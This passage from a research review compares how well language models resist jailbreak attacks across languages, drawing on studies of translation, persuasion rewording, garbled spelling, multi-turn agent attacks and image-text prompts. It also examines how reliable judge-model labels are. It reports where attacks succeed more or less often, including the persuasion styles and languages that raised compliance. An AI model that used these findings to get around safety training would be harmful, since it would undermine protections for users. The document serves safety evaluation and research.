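| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% / 7.5% | 80.7% / 79.9% | 8.4% / 12.6% | 11.9% / 8.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% / 11.6% | 78.7% / 78.1% | 3.4% / 10.3% | 18.5% / 12.9% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% / 9.0% | 72.1% / 78.7% | 4.8% / 12.3% | 24.3% / 10.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% / 15.6% | 64.8% / 75.5% | 9.1% / 8.9% | 28.7% / 17.1% |

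The unsafe rate alone can hide a large drop in refusals. GPT-3.5's unsafe rate is nearly the same in English and the African languages, but its refusals fall by more than two-thirds in the African languages, where off-target answers replace them. When off-target answers are excluded, GPT-3.5 complied with 41.5% of prompts in English and 68.2% in the African languages.

Six of the sixteen models have a lower unsafe rate in the African languages than in English. For GPT-3.5 and Grok-3, the difference disappears when off-target answers are excluded. The other four, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok-4.3, Grok-4 and Gemma-3-27B, also comply less often in the African languages. Grok-4 and Gemma-3-27B refuse a larger share of all prompts in those languages than in English. Misunderstanding cannot explain this if GPT-4.1 labelled the refusals correctly.

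The Grok results agree with those of *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which found the whole Grok family least safe in English. The researchers also read 300 prompts and answers from models with this pattern and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

*TukaBench* also includes harmless requests, which help show why models give off-target answers. Across eight models, 13% of answers to these requests were off-target in English and 28% in six African languages. Because the requests contain nothing dangerous to evade, the increase probably reflects poor comprehension.

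In another test, the researchers mixed English into the African-language prompts. Off-target answers became rarer in ten of twelve models, as expected if the English helped the models understand. In seven of those ten, the unsafe rate also fell, so refusals increased. Better understanding does not necessarily lead to more harmful answers. The English words may have prompted some of the refusals, because models learn to refuse mostly in English.

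### What native speakers found

All of these figures depend on GPT-4.1's labels. To check them, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled answers that Grok-3, Grok-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-3.2 gave to the same 50 prompts. The last column of the table gives the share of answers on which GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of the three speakers.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Off-target | Compliance | Agreement with GPT-4.1 |
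|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% | 57.0% |

Amharic is the safest of the six languages by unsafe rate but the least safe by compliance. Swahili is the safest by that second measure, by a wide margin. The models refused only 15% of the Amharic requests, and their unsafe rate was low because 63% of their answers missed the point. Misunderstanding alone, without any attack, made the ranking by unsafe rate misleading.

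GPT-4.1 also seems to have overcounted refusals in Amharic. It labeled 57% to 97% of GPT-5.2's Amharic responses as refusals, depending on the prompt set, while native speakers counted 18% in a sample of 50 prompts. The paper does not say which of the three prompt sets the sample came from, but GPT-4.1's figure for any mix of them should be at least 57%. It probably mistook many off-target or harmful answers for refusals.

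If so, the compliance figures based on GPT-4.1's labels may be too low for some African languages. This weakens Grok-4 as a counter-case. Native speakers counted 53% of its answers in the African languages as refusals, while GPT-4.1 counted 79% on the full prompt sets. The native speakers labelled no answers from Gemma-3-27B and no answers in English, so the Gemma-3-27B counter-case and every comparison with English still depend on the judge model.

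A different judge model would help only a little. Overall, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5 agreed with the native speakers more often than GPT-4.1 did (69.5% and 68.2%, against 65.1%), but they agreed less often in Swahili. Some answers are hard to classify. For 14% of the Amharic answers, the three native speakers chose three different labels, compared with 2% to 6% in the other languages. The researchers left these answers out of the agreement scores.

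### How far to trust judge models elsewhere

A judge model can agree closely with native speakers even in a language with little training text. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared its judge with native speakers and found Cohen's kappas of 0.84 for Hindi, 0.84 for Bengali, which Deng and colleagues class as low-resource, and 0.81 for Marathi. However, these scores only measure agreement on whether an answer is "safe" or "unsafe". A judge can score well on that and still confuse refusals with off-target answers, because both are safe.

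The type of label matters even in languages with plenty of text. Zhou and colleagues had people check 185 answers to prompts that combined English with Chinese or Spanish. Both of their judge models matched the human labels more often on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it gave unsafe help, and an unsafe rate depends directly on the second label.

Many researchers have not checked their judge models in the languages they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that relied on agreement figures from an English test, and another that questioned its judge's Arabic but did not measure it. A third reported excellent agreement with experts, but only for two languages combined, which could hide a weak result in one of them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global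 Languages* (2026), an account of a multilingual testing exercise, concludes that judge models are a promising starting point but still need human oversight, especially where the harm is subtle.

Judge errors would not always exaggerate the reversal. A judge that misses harmful answers in Telugu makes Telugu look safer than it is, under attack or not, while one that labels confused answers as harmful makes it look less safe. Judge errors could explain a reversal only if they differed between plain and adversarial prompts as well as between languages, so agreement scores that pool the two kinds of prompt cannot show whether they do explain it.

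### The same count under attack

*TukaBench* includes an adversarial condition, in which an automated attack garbles some of the request's characters and tries up to seven versions, ending with the original. The appendix gives results for English and the African languages. The averages below cover six African languages and the eleven models with complete results both with and without the attack, and they weight the three prompt sets equally.

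| | Harmful | Refused | Off-target | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 14.8% | 79.4% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| African languages, plain | 16.0% | 64.0% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| English, attack | 25.4% | 69.0% | 5.6% | 26.9% |
| African languages, attack | 36.6% | 46.7% | 16.7% | 43.9% |

These results go against the reversal. The attack widens the gap in unsafe rates from about one percentage point to eleven, with the African languages less safe, and the gap in compliance from 4 points to 17. Under attack, all eleven models have a higher unsafe rate in the African languages than in English. Gemma-3-27B shows the opposite of a reversal, since it was less safe in English on plain queries (26.1% against 15.6%) but less safe in the African languages under attack (45.3% against 41.1%).

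Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is missing from the main table of plain results, is an exception. On the 343 locally written prompts, the attack succeeded 48.4% of the time in English and 27.7% on average in the seven African languages. The model also refused more often in the African languages (58% against 48%), so off-target answers do not explain the difference. Without plain results for English, it is unclear whether the attack changed the order.

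The attack's design partly explains why the results differ from Atil and colleagues'. Because the attack includes the original request among the versions it tries, it can hardly succeed less often than the plain query. Atil and colleagues' logic attack, by contrast, lowered unsafe rates in several low-resource languages, which contributed to the reversal they found. Garbled spelling is probably also easier to read than a formula built from isolated Telugu words. Under the competence explanation, the reversal should be weaker for attacks that are easier to follow, which fits both results.

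The judge's errors matter more in this design too. GPT-4.1 labels the answer to each version as harmful or not, and the search stops at the first "harmful" label, so every extra version adds another chance of a mistake. If the judge mislabeled 3% of harmless answers as harmful, and the errors were independent, about 19% of requests that never got a harmful answer would count as successes after seven tries. The real error rate is unknown, but it could be higher in Amharic than in English.

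### Weaker models and stronger ones

Small models show something closer to the reversal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. They varied the language of the request but kept the page in English. If a model chose to open the page, the researchers recorded whether its answer was harmful.

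Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers in 64.3% of these cases when the request was in English, and in an average of 52.7% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. The rate was lower in those languages mainly because the models did not understand some of the requests. Most of the harmless answers that the researchers audited in those languages were unusable.

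For four closed models, by contrast, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages, and the share of refusals was smaller outside English. The models also opened the page more often when the request was not in English, so the two averages cover somewhat different requests. This difference does not explain the increase, because when Nawal and colleagues kept only the requests for which a model had opened the page in English, the closed models' share of harmful answers still rose from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9%, depending on the language.

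Atil and colleagues found a similar division, with the reversal concentrated in the models least proficient in Swahili. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit the division consistently. It is one of Nawal and colleagues' small models, but in their study it gave more harmful answers in the four lower-resource languages (about 71%) than in English (about 63%). In Atil and colleagues' study, it showed the reversal under both attacks. The result evidently depends on what the model has to understand and how much the prompt helps it, as well as on its size.

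Harmless answers can be hard to interpret even in languages with more text. When Nawal and colleagues told the small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, automated audits classed only 40.0% of the harmless answers as genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either blamed language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer. Models that also process images show the same problem. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) found both lower attack success and very low refusal rates in several low-resource languages, which it called "robustness-by-failure".

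### What counts as a harmful answer

So far, off-target answers have counted as harmless, but some researchers count them as successful attacks. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, translates answers into English and counts an attack as successful unless its classifier labels the answer a refusal. Applied to the same *TukaBench* answers, that rule would give average unsafe rates for plain requests of 21.9% in English and 37.3% in the African languages, widening the gap from 1.4 points to 15.4.

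Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of such choices. They tried Yong and colleagues' translation attack on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests in the same four languages and again counting a request as successful if it worked in any of them. They translated the answers back into English and judged success in three ways. One method checked whether an answer lacked the usual refusal phrases, another used a trained classifier, and the third used a judge model to score how specific and convincing the answer was.

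The table gives the success rates, first for the plain English requests and then for the translated ones.

| How success was judged | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 0% / 92% | 30% / 100% | 8% / 96% |
| Trained classifier | 0% / 50% | 4% / 80% | 0% / 58% |
| Specific and convincing answer | 0% / 2% | 24% / 6% | 0% / 0% |

Translation into low-resource languages was the most successful of eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. Many of the responses did not answer the request. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

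Even the familiar finding about plain queries almost disappears under the strictest measure. Llama 2 and Qwen3 gave almost no useful harmful answers in any language, and Vicuna gave more in English, although the translated requests had four chances to succeed and the English ones had only one. However, these are small models with limited ability in Zulu or Guarani, and the researchers had not checked their third judge against human labels. More capable models do give harmful answers in such languages. Native speakers in *TukaBench* found that about a third of the answers they read were harmful.

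The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time would then succeed at least once for about 60% of requests within 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each plain English request 100 times, with no attack added, and the success rate by the strictest measure rose from zero to 50%. A fair comparison between languages therefore needs the same number of attempts in each.

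The limit on answer length can also distort comparisons. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reports that changing only this limit can shift attack success rates by up to 30 points. Developers usually set it in tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. *TukaBench* notes that current models need many more tokens for text in Amharic script than for a similar amount in the Latin alphabet, so the same limit may cut off an Amharic answer earlier than an English one, before it becomes useful or harmful.

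The idea of scoring answers by their usefulness comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores the average of how specific and how convincing it is, each rated from 0 to 1. A high score therefore requires a model to be both willing and able to answer. When the researchers compared earlier measures with human ratings of 1,361 answers, searching for refusal phrases overstated the success of attacks by 0.48 on that scale, while their own method was off by 0.01.

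The researchers traced much of the exaggeration to a side effect of the attacks. Disguising a request can make a model less likely to refuse, but it can also make the answer worse. To separate the two effects, they applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without any disguise, so any loss of quality had to come from the disguise. The attacks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The researchers then gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions disguised in the same ways, and again the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to lower its score most.

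An adversarial prompt can thus raise compliance while lowering the quality of the answer, even in English. The loss of quality may be greater in a language the model knows less well, as the competence explanation requires, but StrongREJECT did not compare languages in these two experiments. Researchers could measure that loss without refusals confusing the result by asking a model harmless questions, disguised in the same way, in English and Telugu.

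## Other automated tests with translated adversarial prompts

Atil and colleagues found the clearest reversal with logical formulas. If the competence explanation is right, the reversal should be weaker for attacks in ordinary sentences. Several studies from 2026 provide a test of this, because their attacks range from polite persuasion to long conversations.

### Persuasion in four Indian languages

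*IndicSafeEval* uses the most natural wording. The researchers began with 300 harmful questions in ten categories, and GPT-5.1 reworded each in six persuasive styles, such as citing an authority or presenting the request as research. Google Translate then put the 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Native speakers rated how well 50 translations in each language preserved the meaning, and the average scores ranged from 4.80 to 4.93 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

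Averaged over five open models, the attacks succeeded 72.3% of the time in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali, 66.2% in English and 58.6% in Punjabi. The English rate falls between those for the Indian languages, so the averages do not seem to show that attacks work better or worse in English. But two of the models distort these averages. One is Llama-3-Nanda-10B, a version of Llama 3 adapted for Hindi, on which attacks succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi and only 23% to 38% in the other Indian languages. Without it, Bengali would have the highest average of the four Indian languages.

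The English scores of Nanda and of Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from an Indian company, are also doubtful. Each category contains 30 questions, so every score for a category and style should be a multiple of 3.33%. The other three models' scores fit this pattern, but Sarvam-M's English scores include 88.5% and 35.8%, and Nanda's have the same problem. The researchers must have used a different number of prompts or a different calculation for these two models. Both average about 50% in English, far below the other three, and pull the English average down.

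Only the other three models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, have published results for plain queries, and their averages show the reversal.

| Language | Plain | With persuasion | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.6% | 76.9% | 42 |
| Hindi | 41.6% | 75.0% | 33 |
| Bengali | 44.3% | 76.8% | 32 |
| Marathi | 47.0% | 74.9% | 28 |
| Punjabi | 52.3% | 67.5% | 15 |

English is the safest language on plain queries and the least safe under attack, though only by a tenth of a point. Punjabi shows the opposite pattern. Under attack, the other four languages score within two points of one another, so the difference is mostly between Punjabi and the rest.

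The unsafe rates for plain questions are high partly because the questions include political lobbying and financial advice, which break the companies' usage policies but models often answer anyway. Averaged over the five languages, each of the three models gave harmful answers to at least 94% of the plain lobbying questions. The reversal is larger for illegal activity, which is closer to what most safety benchmarks test. In this category, persuasion raised the average unsafe rate from 7.8% to 83.5% in English and from 25.6% to 69.4% in Punjabi.

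Gemma accounts for much of the overall result. Persuasion raised its unsafe rate from 39.0% to 85.4% in English but only from 61.0% to 64.0% in Punjabi, and lowered it from 73.3% to 53.3% on Punjabi fraud questions. Llama's unsafe rate rose from 27.0% to 67.3% in English and from 60.7% to 65.1% in Punjabi, which left Llama slightly less safe in English than in Punjabi. Qwen was slightly less safe in English both with and without persuasion.

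Meta's Llama 3.1 has official support and safety tuning for Hindi but not for Bengali, Marathi or Punjabi. On plain queries, it was safer in Hindi (51.7%) than in the other three languages (60.4% on average). Under attack, it was slightly less safe in Hindi (71.6% against 68.3%). Safety training in Hindi seems to have helped a little with plain requests and not at all with persuasive ones. However, the attack figures may be too low because they include seven scores of exactly zero for financial advice in Hindi and Bengali, although the model answered most of the plain financial questions in those languages harmfully. The zeros more likely reflect missing data than perfect refusal.

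### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

The researchers attribute the lower attack success rate for Punjabi prompts to models' weaker Punjabi. They tested this on only the illegal-activity questions by telling a model to answer the Punjabi prompts in English, and the attack success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%.

The paper does not name the model, but the scores without the instruction are identical to Gemma's in all six persuasive styles. The same questions asked in English succeeded against Gemma 88.9% of the time, so letting the model write in English closed about two-thirds of the gap between Punjabi and English. The model must have understood many of the Punjabi prompts that had failed, and must have had more trouble writing a harmful answer in Punjabi than reading the request.

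This is good evidence for the competence explanation, though it comes from 180 prompts and one small model. The instruction to "always respond in English" might also have made Gemma more willing to answer. The researchers don't report giving the same instruction with English prompts, which would have tested this.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gemini compared Qwen's answers to the same prompts in the four Indian languages and ranked them by harmfulness. It ranked the Punjabi answer least harmful in 95% of comparisons, both for illegal activity and for physical harm. Yet the attack success rate against Qwen was only five to seven percentage points lower in Punjabi than in the other three languages. Many Punjabi answers were harmful enough to count as successes but still less harmful than the Hindi or Bengali answers to the same prompts.

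Poor language skills do not explain every low success rate in the study. The next table separates harmful answers from refusals. The third column contains answers scored 2 or 3, which range from cautious generalities to partial help. The study had no separate label for off-target answers, so either of the last two groups may include some. Compliance is defined as before.

| Model and language | Harmful | Neither | Refused or redirected | Compliance |
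|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi | 71.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Punjabi | 65.1% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Hindi | 75.3% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Punjabi | 64.0% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 76% |
| Nanda 10B, Hindi | 68.3% | 16.7% | 15.0% | 82% |
| Nanda 10B, Bengali | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.5% | 31% |
| Nanda 10B, Punjabi | 23.2% | 21.8% | 55.0% | 30% |

The competence explanation fits Llama well. Llama almost never refused in Punjabi, and attacks succeeded less often than in Hindi only because more of its answers were incomplete. The explanation fits Gemma only partly, because Gemma gave more partial answers in Punjabi but also refused more often.

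Nanda, by contrast, refused or redirected more than half of the prompts in Bengali and Punjabi. Its refusal rate in Punjabi ranged from 38.7% when the prompt gave a logical justification to 75.0% when it presented the request as creative or academic, and the range in Bengali was almost as wide. Nanda could evidently process the prompts well enough to respond differently to different kinds of persuasion, rather than just producing stock refusals.

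The researchers attribute Nanda's lower success rates to its limited exposure to languages other than Hindi and English. Limited exposure may be the cause, but not because the model failed to understand the prompts. Alternatively, adapting Llama 3 to Hindi may have weakened its refusals more in Hindi than in other languages. Comparing Nanda with the original Llama 3 on the same prompts would test this.

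### Larger models and smaller ones

*IndicSafeEval* also tested two other models on the physical-harm questions, without an English comparison. Attack success rates for Llama 3.3 70B were 53.9% in Bengali, 48.3% in Hindi, 45.6% in Marathi and 39.4% in Punjabi, which is the order expected for an attack that depends on language skills. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was safest in Hindi (34.8%) and much less safe in Punjabi (52.2%) and Bengali (52.7%). The safest language therefore differed even between two fairly capable models, although the sample is small and GPT-4o-mini's percentages imply that some of its answers are missing.

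Size alone is therefore a poor guide to safety. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to about 5 billion parameters against twelve attack methods, using 70 harmful questions. They found that safety was more closely related to training data and methods than to the number of parameters. For instance, models trained on example answers were usually safer than versions that were then also trained on preferred and rejected answers.

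Wang and colleagues also found that 37.3% of the models gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain queries. These models have little protection in any language for an attack to remove. The reversal requires a model that reliably refuses plain queries in English. Some of the smallest models, such as those in the TinyLlama family, also repeated themselves in their harmful answers, so weak writing can limit the damage even without a change of language.

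### Where Indian languages were less safe

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, reached the opposite conclusion from *IndicSafeEval*. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, contains 140 prompts from AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and 140 from MM-SafetyBench, which covers harms such as fraud and hate speech. They used a translation model to translate all 280 into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. They tested three open models, GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

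| Language | Harmful | Refused | Neither | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 39.3% | 56.0% | 11% |
| Hindi | 6.1% | 43.8% | 50.1% | 12% |
| Marathi | 10.4% | 40.7% | 48.9% | 20% |
| Assamese | 10.2% | 29.9% | 59.9% | 25% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% | 50% |
| Kannada | 21.1% | 21.4% | 57.5% | 50% |

The last two columns assume that the judge never labelled an answer as both harmful and a refusal. On that assumption, compliance rises from about one in ten in English to one in two in Gujarati and Kannada. Llama 3 8B was the least safe of the three models, with unsafe rates above 45% in both languages.

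Shukla and colleagues report that after translation, the adversarial prompts from AttaQ undermined safety more than the prompts from MM-SafetyBench. They conclude that safety training depends on English sentence structure and fails when translation changes that structure. If so, disguising a harmful request and putting it in a less familiar language would reinforce each other, and the reversal should not occur.

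The comparison between the two sets is weaker than it sounds. Shukla and colleagues do not give separate figures for them, and they say that the MM-SafetyBench prompts mostly produced hallucinated or misaligned answers and hardly affected the refusal and success rates. MM-SafetyBench was built for models that process images as well as text, so its questions may make less sense without the pictures. That would explain why more than half of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals even in English. The smaller increase for these prompts may therefore be poor evidence of how well safety carries over to other languages.

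It is also doubtful that the AttaQ prompts were adversarial in the sense used here. Shukla and colleagues say they contain role-play and obfuscated instructions, but the only prompt they print in full, in an example of an evasive answer in Kannada, is an undisguised question about phishing emails. If most of the prompts were like that, CompositeHarm is largely a test of plain queries, and its results are already familiar from such tests. This would also explain how a model as small as Llama 3 8B could be so unsafe in Kannada, since a short, direct question is easy to follow.

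The paper says that answers outside the two main categories increased sharply in Indian languages, but its averages do not support this, because the share was 56.0% in both English and Gujarati. Off-target answers therefore cannot account for the gap between those two languages. The English unsafe rate of 4.7% deserves some caution because it is identical to one the paper quotes from a separate study of European languages, in which models refused twice as often.

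### Agents and longer conversations

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search the web or send messages. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The attack uses a simulated user who spreads the task over several messages and adapts to each reply. It could try up to ten plans for each of 176 prompts, which covered 44 tasks, and it counted as successful if the agent completed every step of one plan.

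In English, this was more effective than asking for the whole task at once. The average score for harmful task completion rose from 35.1% to 72.7% for Qwen3-Next, from 24.3% to 34.1% for GPT-5.1, and from 45.9% to 50.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues borrowed a method from medical statistics. Suppose an agent has withstood every plan so far. The hazard is the probability that the next plan succeeds, and the hazard ratio compares this between a given language and English. In their model, the hazard for task *i* at plan *s* is

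h(i, s, language) = h₀(i, s) × exp(β)

where h₀ is the hazard in English and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for the language. Each task has its own h₀, so a hard task is compared only with itself. A ratio below 1 means that the agent is safer than in English, and a ratio above 1 means that it is less safe. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals, with those that exclude 1 in bold.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
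|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | **1.04–1.64** |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | **1.11–1.79** |
| Hindi | **0.62–0.98** | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | **1.18–2.08** |
| Telugu | **0.44–0.74** | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Language had no consistent effect. Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, which is more than the one or so expected by chance, but two of the five indicate greater safety and three indicate less. GPT-5.1 shows no clear difference between English and any other language, although its intervals are too wide to rule out moderate differences.

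The largest effect is again in Telugu, where each new plan was a little over half as likely to succeed against Qwen3-Next as in English. The researchers read the conversations and found that the agent often called the right tools but got results that did not complete the task. It was willing to help but did so badly, which fits the competence explanation. Another version of Qwen3-Next wrote the attacker's messages, so clumsy Telugu in those messages might also have contributed. But the researchers used the same attacker against GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and neither was clearly safer in Telugu.

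Talokar and colleagues also gave the agents harmless tasks, which most studies of translated attacks omit. Scores were similar in every language. In English and Telugu they were 79.2% and 76.2% for Qwen3-Next, 77.8% and 77.3% for GPT-5.1, and 76.0% and 73.9% for Gemini. If the competence explanation is right, low-resource languages should give models this capable little protection, and the results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini fit this. Qwen3-Next's drop in score in Telugu seems too small to explain its much lower hazard, though each harmless task came in a single message and so did not test longer conversations.

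The attack may also reduce the effect of misunderstandings, because a simulated user can rephrase a prompt that confuses the model, whereas a fixed prompt would fail. Writing the plans in English first does not seem to explain the lack of a consistent language effect. Talokar and colleagues repeated the test with plans written directly in the language of the attack and reached the same conclusion.

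Outside filters showed a clearer language gap than the agents did. OpenAI's moderation service reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful task completion by 12.5% in English and 17.2% in French, but by only 7.1% in Urdu and 2.4% in Telugu. A simple safety instruction to the agent worked about equally well across languages, with reductions of 38.9% in English and 36.7% in Telugu. Adding a filter that works mainly in one language may therefore make an agent that was equally safe in two languages safer in one than in the other.

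### Attacks that combine images and text

Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, released 47,524 adversarial prompts for models that process both images and text. In an appendix, they report attack success rates for nine open models after translating the text of such prompts. They do not state the original language, which was presumably English. They call Turkish and Farsi low-resource, although Atil and colleagues class Turkish as medium-resource.

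| Model | Original | German | Italian | Chinese | Turkish | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 43.0% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 29.5% | 45.7% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 43.4% | 44.4% | 52.1% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 53.5% | 62.0% | 60.4% | 51.1% | 69.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 45.7% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 80.2% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 79.4% |
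| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 84.4% | 66.9% | 72.9% | 84.4% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 67.7% | 46.5% | 40.6% | 47.5% | 21.6% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 60.4% | 42.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 57.2% | 27.5% | 21.0% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 13.9% |

The last three models look like the weaker models in Atil and colleagues' study. Their average attack success rate fell from 61.8% for the original prompts to 37.0% in German, Italian and Chinese and 17.9% in Turkish and Farsi. In each of the first five models, translation into Turkish raised the success rate by 3 to 16 points.

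Gallivanone and colleagues suggest that translation helps an attack only as long as the model can still understand it. As further evidence, they report that mixing sentences in Turkish, Farsi and Khmer lowered the success rate for eight of the nine models. They attribute this to models that no longer understood the prompt and gave irrelevant or harmless answers. But they did not count such answers, and they acknowledge that a model like DeepSeek-VL2 might instead refuse more often when the language is unfamiliar.

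The Chinese results are hard to explain by how well the models know Chinese. Alibaba has good reason to make its Qwen models strong in the language, yet the adversarial prompts succeeded against Qwen3.5 only 19.4% of the time in Chinese, less than half the rate for the original prompts. Qwen3.6 was also safest in Chinese, whereas Google's Gemma was least safe in it. Stronger safety training in Chinese at Alibaba would explain this difference, and would mean that such training can protect against disguised requests as well as plain ones. Without details of how each company trained its models, this is only a guess.

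*PHANTOM* did not include plain queries in this test, so it can show only how language affects the attacks, not whether the order reverses.

### The pattern across studies

The table compares these studies with the two discussed earlier. "Gap" means the difference in unsafe rates between languages with less training text and those with more.

| Study | Attack | Models | Effect of language under attack | Compared with plain queries |
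|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | Logical formulas | Three least proficient in Swahili | Low-resource languages safer | Reversal |
| Atil and colleagues | Logical formulas | Three most proficient in Swahili | Little difference on average | Gap closes |
| Atil and colleagues | Fixed template | Three least proficient in Swahili | Low-resource languages safer | Reversal |
| Atil and colleagues | Fixed template | Three most proficient in Swahili | Low-resource languages less safe | Gap widens |
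| *TukaBench* | Garbled spelling | Eleven, of mixed strength | African languages less safe | Gap widens |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Persuasion | Gemma 3 4B | Punjabi safer than English | Reversal |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Persuasion | Llama 3.1 8B | English and Punjabi nearly equal | Gap closes |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Persuasion | Qwen3 8B | Punjabi slightly safer than English | Same order |
| Shukla and colleagues | Described as adversarial wording | Three open models, 8B to 32B | Gujarati and Kannada least safe | No matched plain queries |
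| Talokar and colleagues | Long conversations | Qwen3-Next | Hindi and Telugu safer | No consistent gap in either test |
| Talokar and colleagues | Long conversations | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash | No difference, or some languages less safe | No consistent gap in either test |
| Gallivanone and colleagues | Images and text | Kimi-VL, DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA 1.6 | Turkish and Farsi safer | Not tested |
| Gallivanone and colleagues | Images and text | Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models | Turkish less safe | Not tested |

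Models tend to be safer under attack in low-resource languages when they are weak in those languages or the prompt is hard to follow. In stronger models the difference usually disappears or reverses. This favours the competence explanation, and the test with English answers to Punjabi prompts suggests that a model's ability to write the language matters as well as its ability to read it. The support is uneven, because most of these studies did not measure how competent each model was in each language.

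Competence cannot explain Nanda's frequent refusals in Bengali and Punjabi or the low success rates of attacks on Qwen in Chinese. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation for both, so the coverage explanation probably accounts for some of the variation between models. But it does not predict a general advantage for low-resource languages under attack.

The English-origin explanation has less support. In the three *IndicSafeEval* models with comparable data, machine-translated persuasion prompts worked almost as well in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi as the originals did in English. Translation also made the *PHANTOM* attacks more effective against several models. Poor translation of isolated words may still have affected the logic attack.

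The counting explanation is harder to judge, because neither *IndicSafeEval* nor CompositeHarm has a label for answers that miss the point.

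## Tests of deployed models by native speakers, governments and developers

Native speakers can correct bad translations and rephrase requests that the model has misunderstood. Tests in which they write, check or judge the conversations can therefore help distinguish problems caused by poor wording from those caused by the model's poor grasp of the language.

### Conversations in four African languages

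*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, published in May 2026 by Dylan Marx and Marcel Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University, tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have successors. All the languages but English are low-resource by Deng and colleagues' classification, but Afrikaans and Swahili each have about nine times as much text in Common Crawl as Zulu and fourteen times as much as Xhosa.

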